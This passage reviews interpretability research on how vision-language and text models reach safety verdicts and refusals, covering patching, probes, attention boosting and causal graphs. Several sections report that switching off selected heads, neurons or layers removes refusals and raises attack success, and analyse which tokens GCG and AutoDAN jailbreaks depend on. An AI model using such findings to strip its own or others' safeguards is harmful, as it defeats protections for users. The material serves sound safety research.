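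Probabilities can make a gradual change look sudden, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences in scores such as z. Suppose P is 0.99 for the safe input and 0.01 for the unsafe one. A patch that moves z 40% of the way gives a recovery of only 0.28, and one that moves it 60% of the way gives 0.72. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues repeated their analysis with z, the layers they had found shifted by at most one layer, so the location of the change is more trustworthy than the steepness of their curves.

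### From the evidence to the final token

Patching at different layers and positions shows that the verdict passes through three places. In early layers, it depends on the evidence: the changed word or the edited region. Patching the changed word restores the safe verdict almost completely, with a peak recovery of 0.99 to 1.02. Patching the edited region gives an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, while patching an equal number of random visual tokens gives at most 0.02. Patching all visual tokens gives 0.79 to 0.90, so the vision encoder must have spread some of the evidence beyond the edited region.

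In middle layers, recovery shifts from the evidence to the text after it, which consists of the rest of the prompt and the formatting tokens before the answer. Recovery there peaks at 0.52 to 0.79 for text pairs and 0.59 to 0.94 for image pairs. In an image pair, this text is identical in both inputs, so its states can differ only because of information from the image.

The verdict then reaches the final token, whose state the model uses to predict the answer. Patching this token in earlier layers has almost no effect (an average recovery of 0.01 to 0.03), but from a certain layer on, recovery is almost complete (0.91 to 0.96). The researchers call the first layer with a mean recovery above 0.5 the handoff layer. It is layer 45 for text pairs and 44 for image pairs in Qwen (64 layers), 19 and 18 in InternVL3 (28 layers), and 26 for both in Gemma-3 (48 layers).

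The results at both ends of this sequence follow from the design. Before the first layer, the changed word is the only difference between the two inputs of a text pair, so patching it must restore everything. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the final token alone, so patching that token must also restore everything. The informative findings are the middle stage and the depth of the handoff. A changed word and a changed patch of pixels could also easily have arrived at different depths. Their agreement isn't an artefact of averaging, since 153 of the 160 pairs cross the 0.5 mark within one layer of their model's handoff layer.

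Patching in the opposite direction, from the unsafe run into the safe one, identifies nearly the same layers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can disagree. In the toy network that needs both channels in order to refuse, patching one channel can stop a refusal but can't start one. The agreement in SSU-Bench suggests that, from the handoff layer on, the verdict doesn't depend jointly on the final token and another position.

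Some text pairs can be judged without the image, such as one about putting a finger in a socket. Qwen judged 23 of the 57 text pairs correctly with no image, compared with 43 with the image. All three handoff layers stayed the same when the analysis was restricted to pairs that a model gets wrong both without an image and with a grey one.

### A route that is not specific to safety

The same three stages appear when the question is unrelated to safety. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary questions about images in four LLaVA models. They found that information moved from the image to the question in the lower and middle layers, and from the question to the final token in the higher layers. On SSU-Bench, answers to the perception questions reach the final token at layers 44, 20 and 26, almost exactly the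 same layers as the safety verdicts.

The handoff layer is therefore where a yes-or-no answer reaches the final token, not a safety layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the one model the two papers share, CARE's key layers are 12 to 14, while SSU-Bench's handoff layer is 20. Both can be right, because CARE blocks a layer, which removes its work at every position, while SSU-Bench patches the final token, which has an effect only once the answer has reached that token.

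Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested the route with attention knockout, the method Zhang and colleagues had used. Setting the score behind an attention weight to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so information no longer passes directly from one position to another. They blocked chosen connections in four to eight neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the gap in z remained between the safe and unsafe inputs. The ranges cover the three main models.

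| Blocked connection | Gap remaining, text pairs | Gap remaining, image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final token reading the evidence | at least 92% | at least 92% |
| Text after the evidence reading the evidence | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Final token reading the text after the evidence | 18–51% | 32–73% |

For image pairs, "the evidence" means all visual tokens. The values in the last two rows come from the windows of layers where each connection matters most.

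The final token's direct connection to the changed word works as a backup, like a channel in the toy network that refuses when at least one channel is 1. When the researchers blocked the final token from reading both the changed word and the text after it, only 12–20% of the gap remained, less than when they blocked the later text alone. The first row, where only the direct connection is blocked, therefore shows that the model can do without that connection, but not that the model never uses it.

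Other tasks may rely more on the direct route. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 on naming objects in 100 images. Stopping the final token from attending to the object's visual tokens and their neighbours lowered performance to 82% of normal when done in middle-to-late layers, and to 67% when done in all layers. A model may be able to name an object from its visual tokens alone, but to recognise a combined hazard it must relate the object to the request.

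Much of the last step also runs through a few attention heads. Blocking 20 heads chosen on half of the text pairs removed 33–59% of the gap on the other half, compared with 2–9% for 20 random heads. Of the 20 most important heads for text pairs, 12 to 16 were also among the top 20 for image pairs. On Gemma's image pairs, though, blocking the top 20 removed only 13% of the gap.

### One direction for words and pixels

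Patching replaces a whole state, including parts unrelated to the verdict. To narrow this down, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues averaged the safe-minus-unsafe difference in the final token's state over the correctly judged pairs, excluding the pair under test. Adding this verdict direction to an unsafe input restores the safe verdict from about the handoff layer on, while random vectors of the same length restore at most 5%.

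A direction computed from image pairs also changes the verdicts on text pairs, and a direction computed from text pairs changes the verdicts on image pairs. At the handoff layer, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. Directions computed from two halves of the same kind of pair are about as similar. This similarity between image and text directions would be hard to explain if they represented red lights or cracked helmets, since the two inputs of a text pair share the same picture.

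The direction could still represent the word "Yes" rather than safety. The researchers checked this by inverting the instruction, so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction at the handoff layer still moved the verdict towards safe, which was now the answer "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen and 45 of 47 for Gemma. A few layers later, the same direction pushed the answer towards "Yes" instead. The researchers couldn't run this check on InternVL3 because it judged only eight pairs correctly under the inverted instruction.

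Adding a vector shows that the direction can change the verdict. To test whether the verdict depends on that direction, the researchers removed it from five layers around the handoff, at every position from the evidence onwards.

| Direction removed | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict direction, text pairs | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| Verdict direction, image pairs | 28% | 10% | −1% |
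| "Yes" minus "No" direction | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Random directions | 92–101% | 92–101% | 92–101% |

The figures are the share of the gap that remains, and the control ranges cover all three models. The effect is large and specific to this direction. The random control is a fairly weak test, because a single random direction holds very little of any signal. The direction for the perception answer would be a stricter control. It is almost perpendicular to the verdict direction in Gemma (cosine −0.03), so removing it would show whether losing any strongly used direction damages the verdict. Edits to a single direction can also work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, so the match with whole-state patching is reassuring.

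### A verdict that is readable before patching changes it

The verdict direction also serves as a probe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues rescaled the final token's states, projected them onto the average difference between the safe and unsafe inputs of the other pairs, and measured how well the projection predicted the model's verdict. The table gives the first layer at which each method passes its threshold, for text and image pairs. The thresholds are a mean recovery of 0.5 for patching and steering, and an AUC of 0.9 for the probe.

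| Model | Layers | Patching | Steering with the other kind of pair | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 44 | 42 / 40 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 / 18 | 19 / 19 | 18 / 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 / 26 | 25 / 26 | 22 / 20 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30 | 17 / 19 | 17 / 18 | 16 / 16 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52 | 28 / 29 | 29 / 28 | 21 / 29 |

The probe usually reaches its threshold before recovery does, by as many as seven layers. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs, while recovery measures how far a patch moves the model's probability. AUC is also computed on all pairs, and recovery only on the correctly judged ones. The gap therefore doesn't show that the verdict sits unused in the final token before the model acts on it.

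A made-up example shows how probing and patching can point to different layers. Suppose the final token's states for safe and unsafe inputs end up 10 units apart along the verdict direction, but are only 1 unit apart at layer 40. If the states within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 units, the probe's AUC at layer 40 is already about 0.99. Copying in the safe state at layer 40 supplies only that 1 unit. The later layers still write the other 9 from the unsafe text, so recovery measured in z would be about 0.1. All of the difference the probe reads in this example contributes to the verdict, but it is only a tenth of the final difference. The number of layers between the two methods also depends on the thresholds used.

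Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar delay in a small vision transformer that counts objects. A probe on the summary token, which the model uses to produce its answer, predicted the count with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. They suggest that attention keeps updating the token until then, which would overwrite an earlier patch.

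They also found the reverse. In the middle layers, the tokens of individual objects predicted the total poorly, yet patching one could change the model's count. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from these tokens accurately, but patching them had no effect. SSU-Bench can't show such mismatches because its probe comparison covers only the final token. A more demanding comparison would probe the text after the evidence, where patching works earlier.

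For the final token, the predictive and causal evidence agree, so the same direction can be used both to monitor verdicts and to control them. The researchers computed this direction from SSU-Bench's image pairs, without any MSSBench data. It predicted the verdicts across all 600 MSSBench pairs with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the three main models. Adding it also changed the verdicts on the MSSBench pairs that the models judge correctly, with a peak recovery above 1.

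That isn't true of every probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the features a probe relies on into those that also affect the model's output and those that don't. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of probe-only features, which mostly changed the probe's reading. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) treats detection and control as separate directions from the start and measures the angle between them.

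The results for random directions show most clearly why the intervention was necessary. SSU-Bench also used 50 random directions as probes, and their median AUC reached 0.79 to 0.87 at its best layer. By the end of the network, the verdict affects so much of the state that almost any direction picks up some of it. But adding random directions to the state changed almost nothing.

The probe also repeats the model's mistakes, so it offers little extra help in finding hazards the model misses. Against the benchmark's labels, rather than the model's verdicts, the probe's AUC at the last layer was within 0.03 of the model's own.

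### Hazards that a model can see but doesn't flag

The three models answered the perception questions correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged only 15 to 28 pairs correctly. They called an unsafe image safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they answered its perception question correctly. A habit of saying "Yes" can't explain these correct answers, because in 54 of the 61 cases they also correctly answered "No" for the safe image.

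Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied the 59 cases in which a model perceived the hazard but judged both images safe. To find where the information about the hazard was lost, they measured how far the model's states moved between the safe and the unsafe image, relative to pairs that the models judged correctly. In the edited region, the states moved as far as in those pairs. In the text after the image, they moved only 9–20% as far, but this rose to 75–85% when the researchers asked the perception question about the same images. The information is thus available in the visual tokens, but little of it reaches the text when the question is about safety.

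A correct answer to "Is the traffic light red?" shows that the model can recognise the hazard when asked about it, but not that it noticed the hazard while judging safety. The question directs the model to the light's colour, whereas with "Can I cross the light now?" the model has to work out that the colour matters. The attention weights suggest that it often didn't notice the hazard, since attention from the text after the image to the edited region was lower in the missed cases than in the successful ones.

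*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of VLMs attended more to the relevant part of the image than to the rest, even when the model answered an ordinary visual question incorrectly. Those errors seemed to arise after the model had attended to the right region, whereas much of the failure on SSU-Bench arises earlier.

### Boosting attention to the hazard

If too little information moves from the image to the text, stronger attention should help. The researchers first tested this by multiplying the attention weights from the text to the marked region by 16, before the weights were rescaled to sum to 1. This recovered 19 of the 59 missed hazards, while the same boost to random visual tokens recovered 10.

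A practical fix can't rely on someone marking the hazard in advance, so the second version scores every visual token by how far it would push the text towards "unsafe" if the attention heads attended only to that token. It then multiplies the attention weights of the top-scoring 10% by 32 in the layers up to about the handoff. If all visual tokens started with equal weights, this would raise the chosen tokens' share of the attention to the image from 10% to 78%.

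The researchers chose the settings on one half of the image pairs and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. The table shows the results summed across the three models.

| Method | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66 | – |
| Boost the highest-scoring visual tokens | 93 | 32 |
| Boost random visual tokens | about 74 | about 14 |
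| Boost all visual tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Shift the threshold for "unsafe" | 78 | 18 |
| Steer the final token towards "unsafe" | 66 | 14 |

Shifting the threshold is an important baseline, because any method that makes a model flag more images will catch some hazards. The threshold shift wrongly flagged 12 of the 142 safe images that the models had classified as safe. The fix wrongly flagged 15 but recovered almost twice as many hazards. The fix also improved the ranking of safe and unsafe inputs in every model, which shifting a threshold can't do. Steering recovered 14 hazards without increasing the number of correct pairs, so it must have made as many pairs wrong as it corrected.

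Unlike CARE's repair of Qwen, this fix also passes a test of whether its location matters. Applying the same boost to the same tokens in later layers, after the text tokens have taken in information from the image, recovered only one hazard.

The gains carried over to MSSBench without retuning. Correctly judged pairs rose from 107 to 137 of 600 for Qwen, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma. False alarms also rose, most in Gemma, which flagged 95 safe images, up from 60. The models also benefited unequally on SSU-Bench, where InternVL3 accounted for 18 of the 32 recovered hazards.

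### From verdicts to ordinary answers

SSU-Bench has only 117 pairs, and most of the tracing uses the ones that a model judges correctly, which leaves 15 image pairs for InternVL3. The three stages therefore describe how a model reaches the right verdict, while the evidence about failures comes from comparing the missed cases with that pattern. After finalizing all their analyses, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues wrote 46 more text pairs, and the handoff layers stayed within one layer of the original values. Muse Glimmer judged only three of the new pairs correctly, too few for the full analysis. The methods also require access to a model's internal states, and the fix requires access to its attention weights, so outside researchers can't apply them to a closed model.

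The models act as classifiers and answer "Yes" or "No". None of the inputs is a jailbreak, and the models never have to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separate in text-only models, so a VLM that classifies an input as unsafe might still help the user with it in an ordinary chat.

One experiment removed the safety instruction and let the models answer each of the 60 prompts freely, once with its safe image and once with its unsafe image. Without steering, 42–53% of the answers warned about a risk. Subtracting twice the verdict direction raised this to 60–82%, while random directions gave 46–48%. For example, Gemma recommended a cracked helmet for a mountain-bike ride without steering, but told the user not to wear it with steering. The direction clearly affects more than a single word. However, the published percentages combine answers about safe and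 unsafe images, so some of the additional warnings may have been false alarms.

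## Ranking single attention heads and neurons

Each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 32 attention heads and 11,008 FFN neurons, so knowing which layer matters still leaves thousands of candidates. There are too many combinations to test, so researchers score each head or neuron, switch off the highest-scoring ones and check whether the model becomes less safe. Which ones they switch off therefore depends on how they calculate the score.

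### Scoring heads by what changes without them

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* scores heads by how much ablating them changes the direction of the model's internal states, not by whether the model still refuses. The researchers recorded the model's final-layer states on 100 harmful requests it had refused and found their main direction, the single direction that best accounts for the whole set. They then switched off one head, found the new main direction and used the angle between the two as that head's score. For example, if the direction moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the score is about 37 degrees.

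A head that helps with every kind of input would also score highly. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with 100 ordinary questions about photographs and dropped any head that ranked in the top k on both lists. This correction is sensible but rough. If k is 10, it keeps a head that ranks 10th for harmful requests and 11th for ordinary questions, although that head may matter equally for both. It can also keep heads that respond to other differences between the two sets, such as the written text in many MM-SafetyBench images.

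Switching off the top five heads raised the attack success rate by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The rate started at zero because the test used only requests that the models had refused. The paper also reports an average increase of 47 points. If that average covers all three models in the study, the increase in the third, Qwen-VL-7B, was only about 15 points.

In the paper's main evaluation on MM-SafetyBench, the undefended LLaVA refused only about 36 of 1,680 requests, and MiniGPT-v2 only about 18. If LLaVA lost 59% of its refusals, its overall attack success rate would rise only from 97.9% to 99.1%. Refusals in models that refuse so rarely may also be so fragile that many kinds of damage would remove them. Switching off five random heads would test this, but the paper doesn't report that control.

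### Selecting neurons by activation or by intervention

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, looked for safety neurons in the FFNs of three VLMs, using harmful inputs in ten languages. They scored each neuron by

score = |average activation| × length of its outgoing weight vector

A neuron's outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream, so the score estimates the size of its contribution. In each layer, they kept the top 3% of neurons for harmful inputs and dropped those also in the top 3% for benign inputs. This selection uses activation statistics without any intervention. They also added an instruction telling the model that the input was harmful and that it must refuse, so some of the selected neurons may respond to the instruction rather than to the harm.

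The intervention came afterwards. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The attack success rates are averages over the ten languages and cover requests whose danger lies mainly in the image or mainly in the text. MGSM tests multilingual mathematics and MM-Vet tests general visual ability.

| Version of the model | Attack success, image risk | Attack success, text risk | MGSM | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
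| Unchanged | 30.71% | 19.57% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random neurons switched off | 26.11% | 20.74% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Selected neurons switched off | 51.23% | 58.44% | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Random neurons trained | 7.66% | 7.34% | – | – |
| Selected neurons trained | 6.19% | 5.47% | 69.4 | 67.5 |

Switching off the selected neurons made the model much less safe but barely changed its general abilities, and switching off random neurons from the same layers had little effect. These two controls make the result considerably better evidence that the neurons have a specific role in safety than the head ablations provide for heads.

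The choice of neurons mattered far less for the repair. Training random neurons achieved 94% of the reduction in attack success that training the selected neurons did for image risks, and 87% for text risks, although Shi and colleagues call the selected neurons "irreplaceable" targets for training. Hase and colleagues found a similar gap between locating facts and editing them.

The repair reportedly updates under 0.03% of the model's parameters, or of its FFN parameters according to one passage. That figure counts only the trained parameters, and many more weights can change. The researchers used LoRA, which trains two small matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. For each selected neuron, this changes a whole row of incoming weights in two of the FFN's three matrices. With up to 3% of neurons selected, up to 2% of the FFN weights can change.

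Ordinary LoRA, which trained 0.11% of the parameters, was slightly less effective than the targeted version and sometimes did more damage. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, it lowered the MM-Vet score from 47.1 to 30.0, while the targeted version raised it to 51.0. But Shi and colleagues give no MM-Vet score for training random neurons, so the advantage could come from changing fewer neurons rather than the right ones.

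Li, Zhang and colleagues used intervention to help select neurons. They first used probes to pick roughly 2,000 candidates, then replaced the neurons' values with their averages on harmless inputs to test their effect on refusal. They trained the probes on whether the model refused, hoping to avoid neurons that merely recognise harmful topics. However, every refused example was harmful and every answered one was safe, so the labels still matched the topic. The intervention was therefore needed to distinguish neurons that affect refusal from those that only recognise harmful topics.

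The search confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text, 88 on average. Switching these off lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used in the search. The image test paired each harmful or safe picture with the same neutral request for instructions. The same procedure then found zero to nine neurons per model, and switching them off had no consistent effect on refusals.

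This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that 70–80% of safety neurons overlapped between image and text risks within a language. But overlapping activations don't show that an image alone can trigger refusal through those neurons. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of neutral requests paired with a harmful picture and 89.2% of those paired with an image containing harmful text. Images may reach the text safety neurons mostly when they contain harmful text that the model can read.

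### Four levels in text-only models

*SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a systematisation of causal research on language-model security, compared interventions on tokens, neurons, layers and whole representations in three text-only models. The token tests started with successful jailbreaks and replaced one token at a time with a neutral one. The other tests started with plain harmful requests that the models had refused.

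| Intervention | Rate before | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, computer-optimised attacks (GCG) | 100% | 26.6% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| One token, fluent attacks (AutoDAN) | 100% | 72.0% | 64.4% | 68.6% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 0% | 46.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Neighbouring layers removed | 0% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Representations shifted towards harmless ones | 0% | 92.8% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

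The token results show that many optimised attacks depend on a single token. Fluent attacks spread their effect over many words, so they often still work after one is removed.

The neuron and layer rows aren't comparable. Zhao, Li and Sun switched off all the selected neurons at once and tried each prompt once. For layers, they counted a prompt as changed if removing any run of neighbouring layers produced a harmful answer. A 32-layer model has 93 runs of one to three layers, so if each removal had an independent 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, 94% of prompts would count as changed. Real removals aren't independent, and their effects varied greatly by layer. In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 was in a decisive run for about 76% of prompts, while layers after 13 almost never were. The location of the decisive layers is therefore more informative than the 92.8% figure.

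Zhao, Li and Sun report that only 1–2% of neurons are critical to safety, but this small percentage may reflect their cut-off more than the model. They selected neurons with extreme weights in a probe, using a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 1.2% of values lie beyond that cut-off, and they report 1.88% and 0.88% for two layers of Llama-2-7B. Switching the selected neurons off shows that they matter as a group, but the main results don't include random neurons for comparison.

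### Parts that matter only together

Scoring parts one at a time can miss important ones completely. If either channel in the toy network could trigger a refusal alone, both would score zero.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

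They also prove that the problem can't always be solved with a better score. A dormant backup and a useless part can have the same activation, the same sensitivity and the same single-ablation effect in the intact model. Their alternative measures each part twice:

growth = effect of removing the part after the main parts are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the toy network with two interchangeable channels, removing B has no effect at first but stops every refusal once A is gone, so B's growth is 1. A channel that the network never uses has a growth of 0. In GPT-2, this measure identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore finds backups for particular heads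 rather than parts that become important in any damaged model. To use it, the researcher must already know the main heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes how much of this compensation comes from dormant backups, arguing that some heads already act as counterweights in the intact model by reducing support for the answer. Suppose some heads add 10 units of support for a name and a counterweight subtracts 40% of that, leaving 6. Removing half of the original 10 units leaves 5 − 2 = 3. Net support falls by 3 instead of 5, although no backup has switched on. Under either explanation, the effect of ablating a single head understates that head's contribution.

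When *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time, most samples showed no significant change. Rankings based on ablating more than half of the heads at once explained the model's behaviour with fewer heads than rankings based on single-head ablation.

In work on safety, Li, Zhang and colleagues dealt with backups by switching off the neurons they had confirmed and searching again, for up to three rounds. This is a practical version of the same idea, but it can still miss two neurons that compensate for each other from the start, because neither would be confirmed in the first round. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also scored heads one at a time, then blocked the top 20 together.

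Zhao, Li and Sun's results may also reflect such joint effects. Switching off the selected neurons in one group of Llama-2-7B's layers at a time gave attack success rates of 10.8% (layers 2–8), 8.0% (layers 12–18) and 0.4% (layers 22–28). These add up to 19.2%, well below the 46.8% from switching them off in all layers together. But the three groups leave out 11 of the 32 layers, which could account for some of the gap.

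### Damage that is not specific to safety

Switching off heads or neurons can cause general damage, which may also explain CARE's results. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied an extreme case in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, using two VLMs that described ordinary photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, switching off four neurons was enough to make the output meaningless. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 14,400. InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing 1,000 or more neurons, depending on the pictured object.

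The collapse was unrelated to safety and also happened with text-only inputs. Yet switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. A random control can therefore show that the chosen neurons are unusual, but not that they are safety neurons.

This matters for the head ablations in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, which include the same LLaVA model. That study counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so repeated characters or an empty answer would count too. About 41% of LLaVA's answers still contained a refusal phrase, so the model can't have collapsed completely, but some of the other answers could have been damaged text.

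Perplexity alone isn't enough to detect such damage. Lu and colleagues found that before LLaVA's final collapse, its descriptions matched the pictures less and less and some outputs contained meaningless words, while perplexity stayed stable. The mathematics and visual tests that Shi and colleagues ran after their ablation are more convincing. Their subtraction step should also help, since the neurons behind LLaVA's collapse were the same for all ten object categories. Neurons that every input needs would probably rank highly on benign inputs too, so the subtraction would remove them from the candidates for ablation.

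An attention head that matters mainly for one task can also affect another. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads separately for classifying objects and for locating them, and found little overlap. Ablating the classification heads nonetheless badly damaged localisation, while ablating heads of low importance did little. A stricter control for safety heads would therefore be to ablate an equal number of heads that matter for an unrelated task. If that also stopped refusals, the effect wouldn't be specific to the safety heads.

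### Early heads or middle FFNs

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* points to early heads, but CARE and the neuron search by Li, Zhang and colleagues point to middle-layer FFNs. Shi and colleagues find the most safety neurons in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B, while Zhao, Li and Sun locate safety in layers 2 to 12 of Llama-2-7B.

Part of the disagreement is only about terminology. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* chose "safety layers" for its repair near the middle of the network, at layer 13 in LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 and layer 17 in Qwen-VL.

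Differences between models may explain some of the rest. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 build on Llama-2-7B, the model in which Zhao, Li and Sun found the early layers most important, while several of the later locations come from Qwen models. But the early heads also appeared in Qwen-VL, so the model family can't be the whole explanation.

The methods probably account for more. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* searched only heads, and Shi and colleagues searched only FFN neurons, so neither study can show whether heads or neurons matter more. The head score is also biased towards early layers, because a change there passes through more of the network before it reaches the final state. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that other parts partly compensate for the loss of many late-layer heads, which could add to this bias.

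The peak at layers 20 to 30 has a different weakness. Shi and colleagues took the same share of neurons from every layer before subtracting the benign ones, so the number left in a layer shows how much the two lists differ there, not how much safety depends on that layer. Their masking test supports the selected neurons as a group but doesn't compare layers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for middle FFNs because they applied the same causal test to neurons in both FFNs and attention outputs. But they read activations at the last input token. In SSU-Bench, information from earlier tokens reached that position only after the middle of the network, so their probes could easily miss early neurons that process the harmful words. A fairer comparison would test heads and FFN neurons at every token position in the same model, with edits of equal size, and measure both refusals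 and accuracy on ordinary questions.

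## LVLM-Interpret: a causal graph over image and text tokens

Unlike the ablation and patching studies, *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) uses causal discovery in the strict sense, as one function of a tool for inspecting VLMs. The nodes of the inferred graph are tokens, such as patches of a photograph and the word "yellow" in the answer. The method is therefore meant to identify the parts of an input that led to an answer, rather than the layer, head or neuron responsible.

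The algorithm needs data on how the tokens vary together, which it takes from the model's attention weights. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, worked out how to do this for models like BERT.

### Attention as a linear causal model

In an attention head, every token has a value vector, and the head's output for a token is a weighted average of these vectors. With one row per token, this is

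Z = AV

where row i of A holds the attention weights of token i, which add up to 1. A linear causal model has a similar form. Each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

X = GX + U, so X = (I − G)⁻¹U

Here G(i, j) is the strength of the arrow from j to i, and (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects along all routes from one variable to another. Rohekar and colleagues match the two equations term by term. The attention matrix A corresponds to (I − G)⁻¹, the value vectors to the noise, and the outputs to the observed variables. On this reading, an attention weight is a total effect and can include effects along indirect routes.

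Causal discovery normally requires many measurements, such as the same variables recorded in many patients. Here there is only one input, so the columns of V stand in for the patients, since each column holds one number per token. If these numbers are uncorrelated between tokens and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is simply

C = AAᵀ

Rohekar and colleagues justify this condition partly with the central limit theorem. That theorem is about why sums tend to follow a bell curve, but it doesn't make the value vectors of different tokens uncorrelated. Two patches of the same shirt probably have similar value vectors. If each patch attends only to itself and their value vectors have a correlation of 0.9, their outputs also have a correlation of 0.9, but AAᵀ gives 0.

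### Testing for a direct link

Take three tokens that each divide their attention equally between themselves and the tokens before them. The rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Rescaling a row doesn't affect correlations, so we can divide each row by its last nonzero entry to get rounder numbers. The covariance is then

C = [[1, 1, 1], [1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 3]]

A chain 1→2→3 with unit weights and unit noise has exactly this covariance. In the chain, X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁ + U₂ and X₃ = X₂ + U₃.

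Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives correlations of 0.707 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.816 between 2 and 3, and 0.577 between 1 and 3. To check whether 1 and 3 are related other than through 2, the algorithm computes their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains when token 2 is held constant:

ρ(1,3 | 2) = (ρ₁₃ − ρ₁₂ρ₂₃) / √((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₂₃²))

Since 0.707 × 0.816 = 0.577, the result is zero and the algorithm removes the edge between 1 and 3. With real data the result is never exactly zero, so the algorithm uses a significance test to decide whether to remove an edge.

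A raw attention map would look different, because token 3 gives tokens 1 and 2 the same weight. Rohekar and colleagues see this difference as the advantage of their method, which filters out associations that another token explains.

But the example also shows that the graph does not describe how the head computes its outputs. The head computes token 3's output directly from all three value vectors, including token 1's, and in parallel with token 2's output. Overwriting token 2's output would therefore leave token 3's unchanged in that layer. The arrow from 2 to 3 belongs to an imagined process with the same correlations. Rohekar and colleagues' theorem is about the process that generated the input, such as how watching one film led a person to choose another. Using the graph to explain the model's own answer also requires assuming that the model depends on the tokens in the same way.

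### Arrows that the data leave undetermined

Even if the covariance is right, it doesn't determine the direction of the arrows. Three graphs reproduce the matrix above exactly:

| Graph | Equations | Noise variances for 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3 | X₂ = X₁ + U₂, X₃ = X₂ + U₃ | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1←2→3 | X₁ = ½X₂ + U₁, X₃ = X₂ + U₃ | ½, 2, 1 |
| 1←2←3 | X₂ = ⅔X₃ + U₂, X₁ = ½X₂ + U₁ | ½, ⅔, 3 |

In the second graph, for example, the covariance of 1 and 3 is ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, as required. If we knew that all the noise terms had equal variance, we could rule out every graph but the first, but Rohekar and colleagues allow the noise scale to differ between variables.

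In the pattern 1→2←3, by contrast, with unit weights and noise, tokens 1 and 3 are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given 2 is −0.5. If we know the sum of two numbers, a high value for one makes a high value for the other less likely. From these two correlations, an algorithm can infer that both arrows point towards 2.

The method outputs a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which represents all the causal graphs consistent with the test results. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means the data don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail, and arrowheads at both ends indicate a hidden common cause. For the three-token example, the PAG is 1 o–o 2 o–o 3.

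Other algorithms determine the direction of more arrows by making stronger assumptions. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common ones. The PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes. LiNGAM can identify the whole graph, but only if the noise is non-Gaussian, and the noise in Rohekar and colleagues' model is Gaussian.

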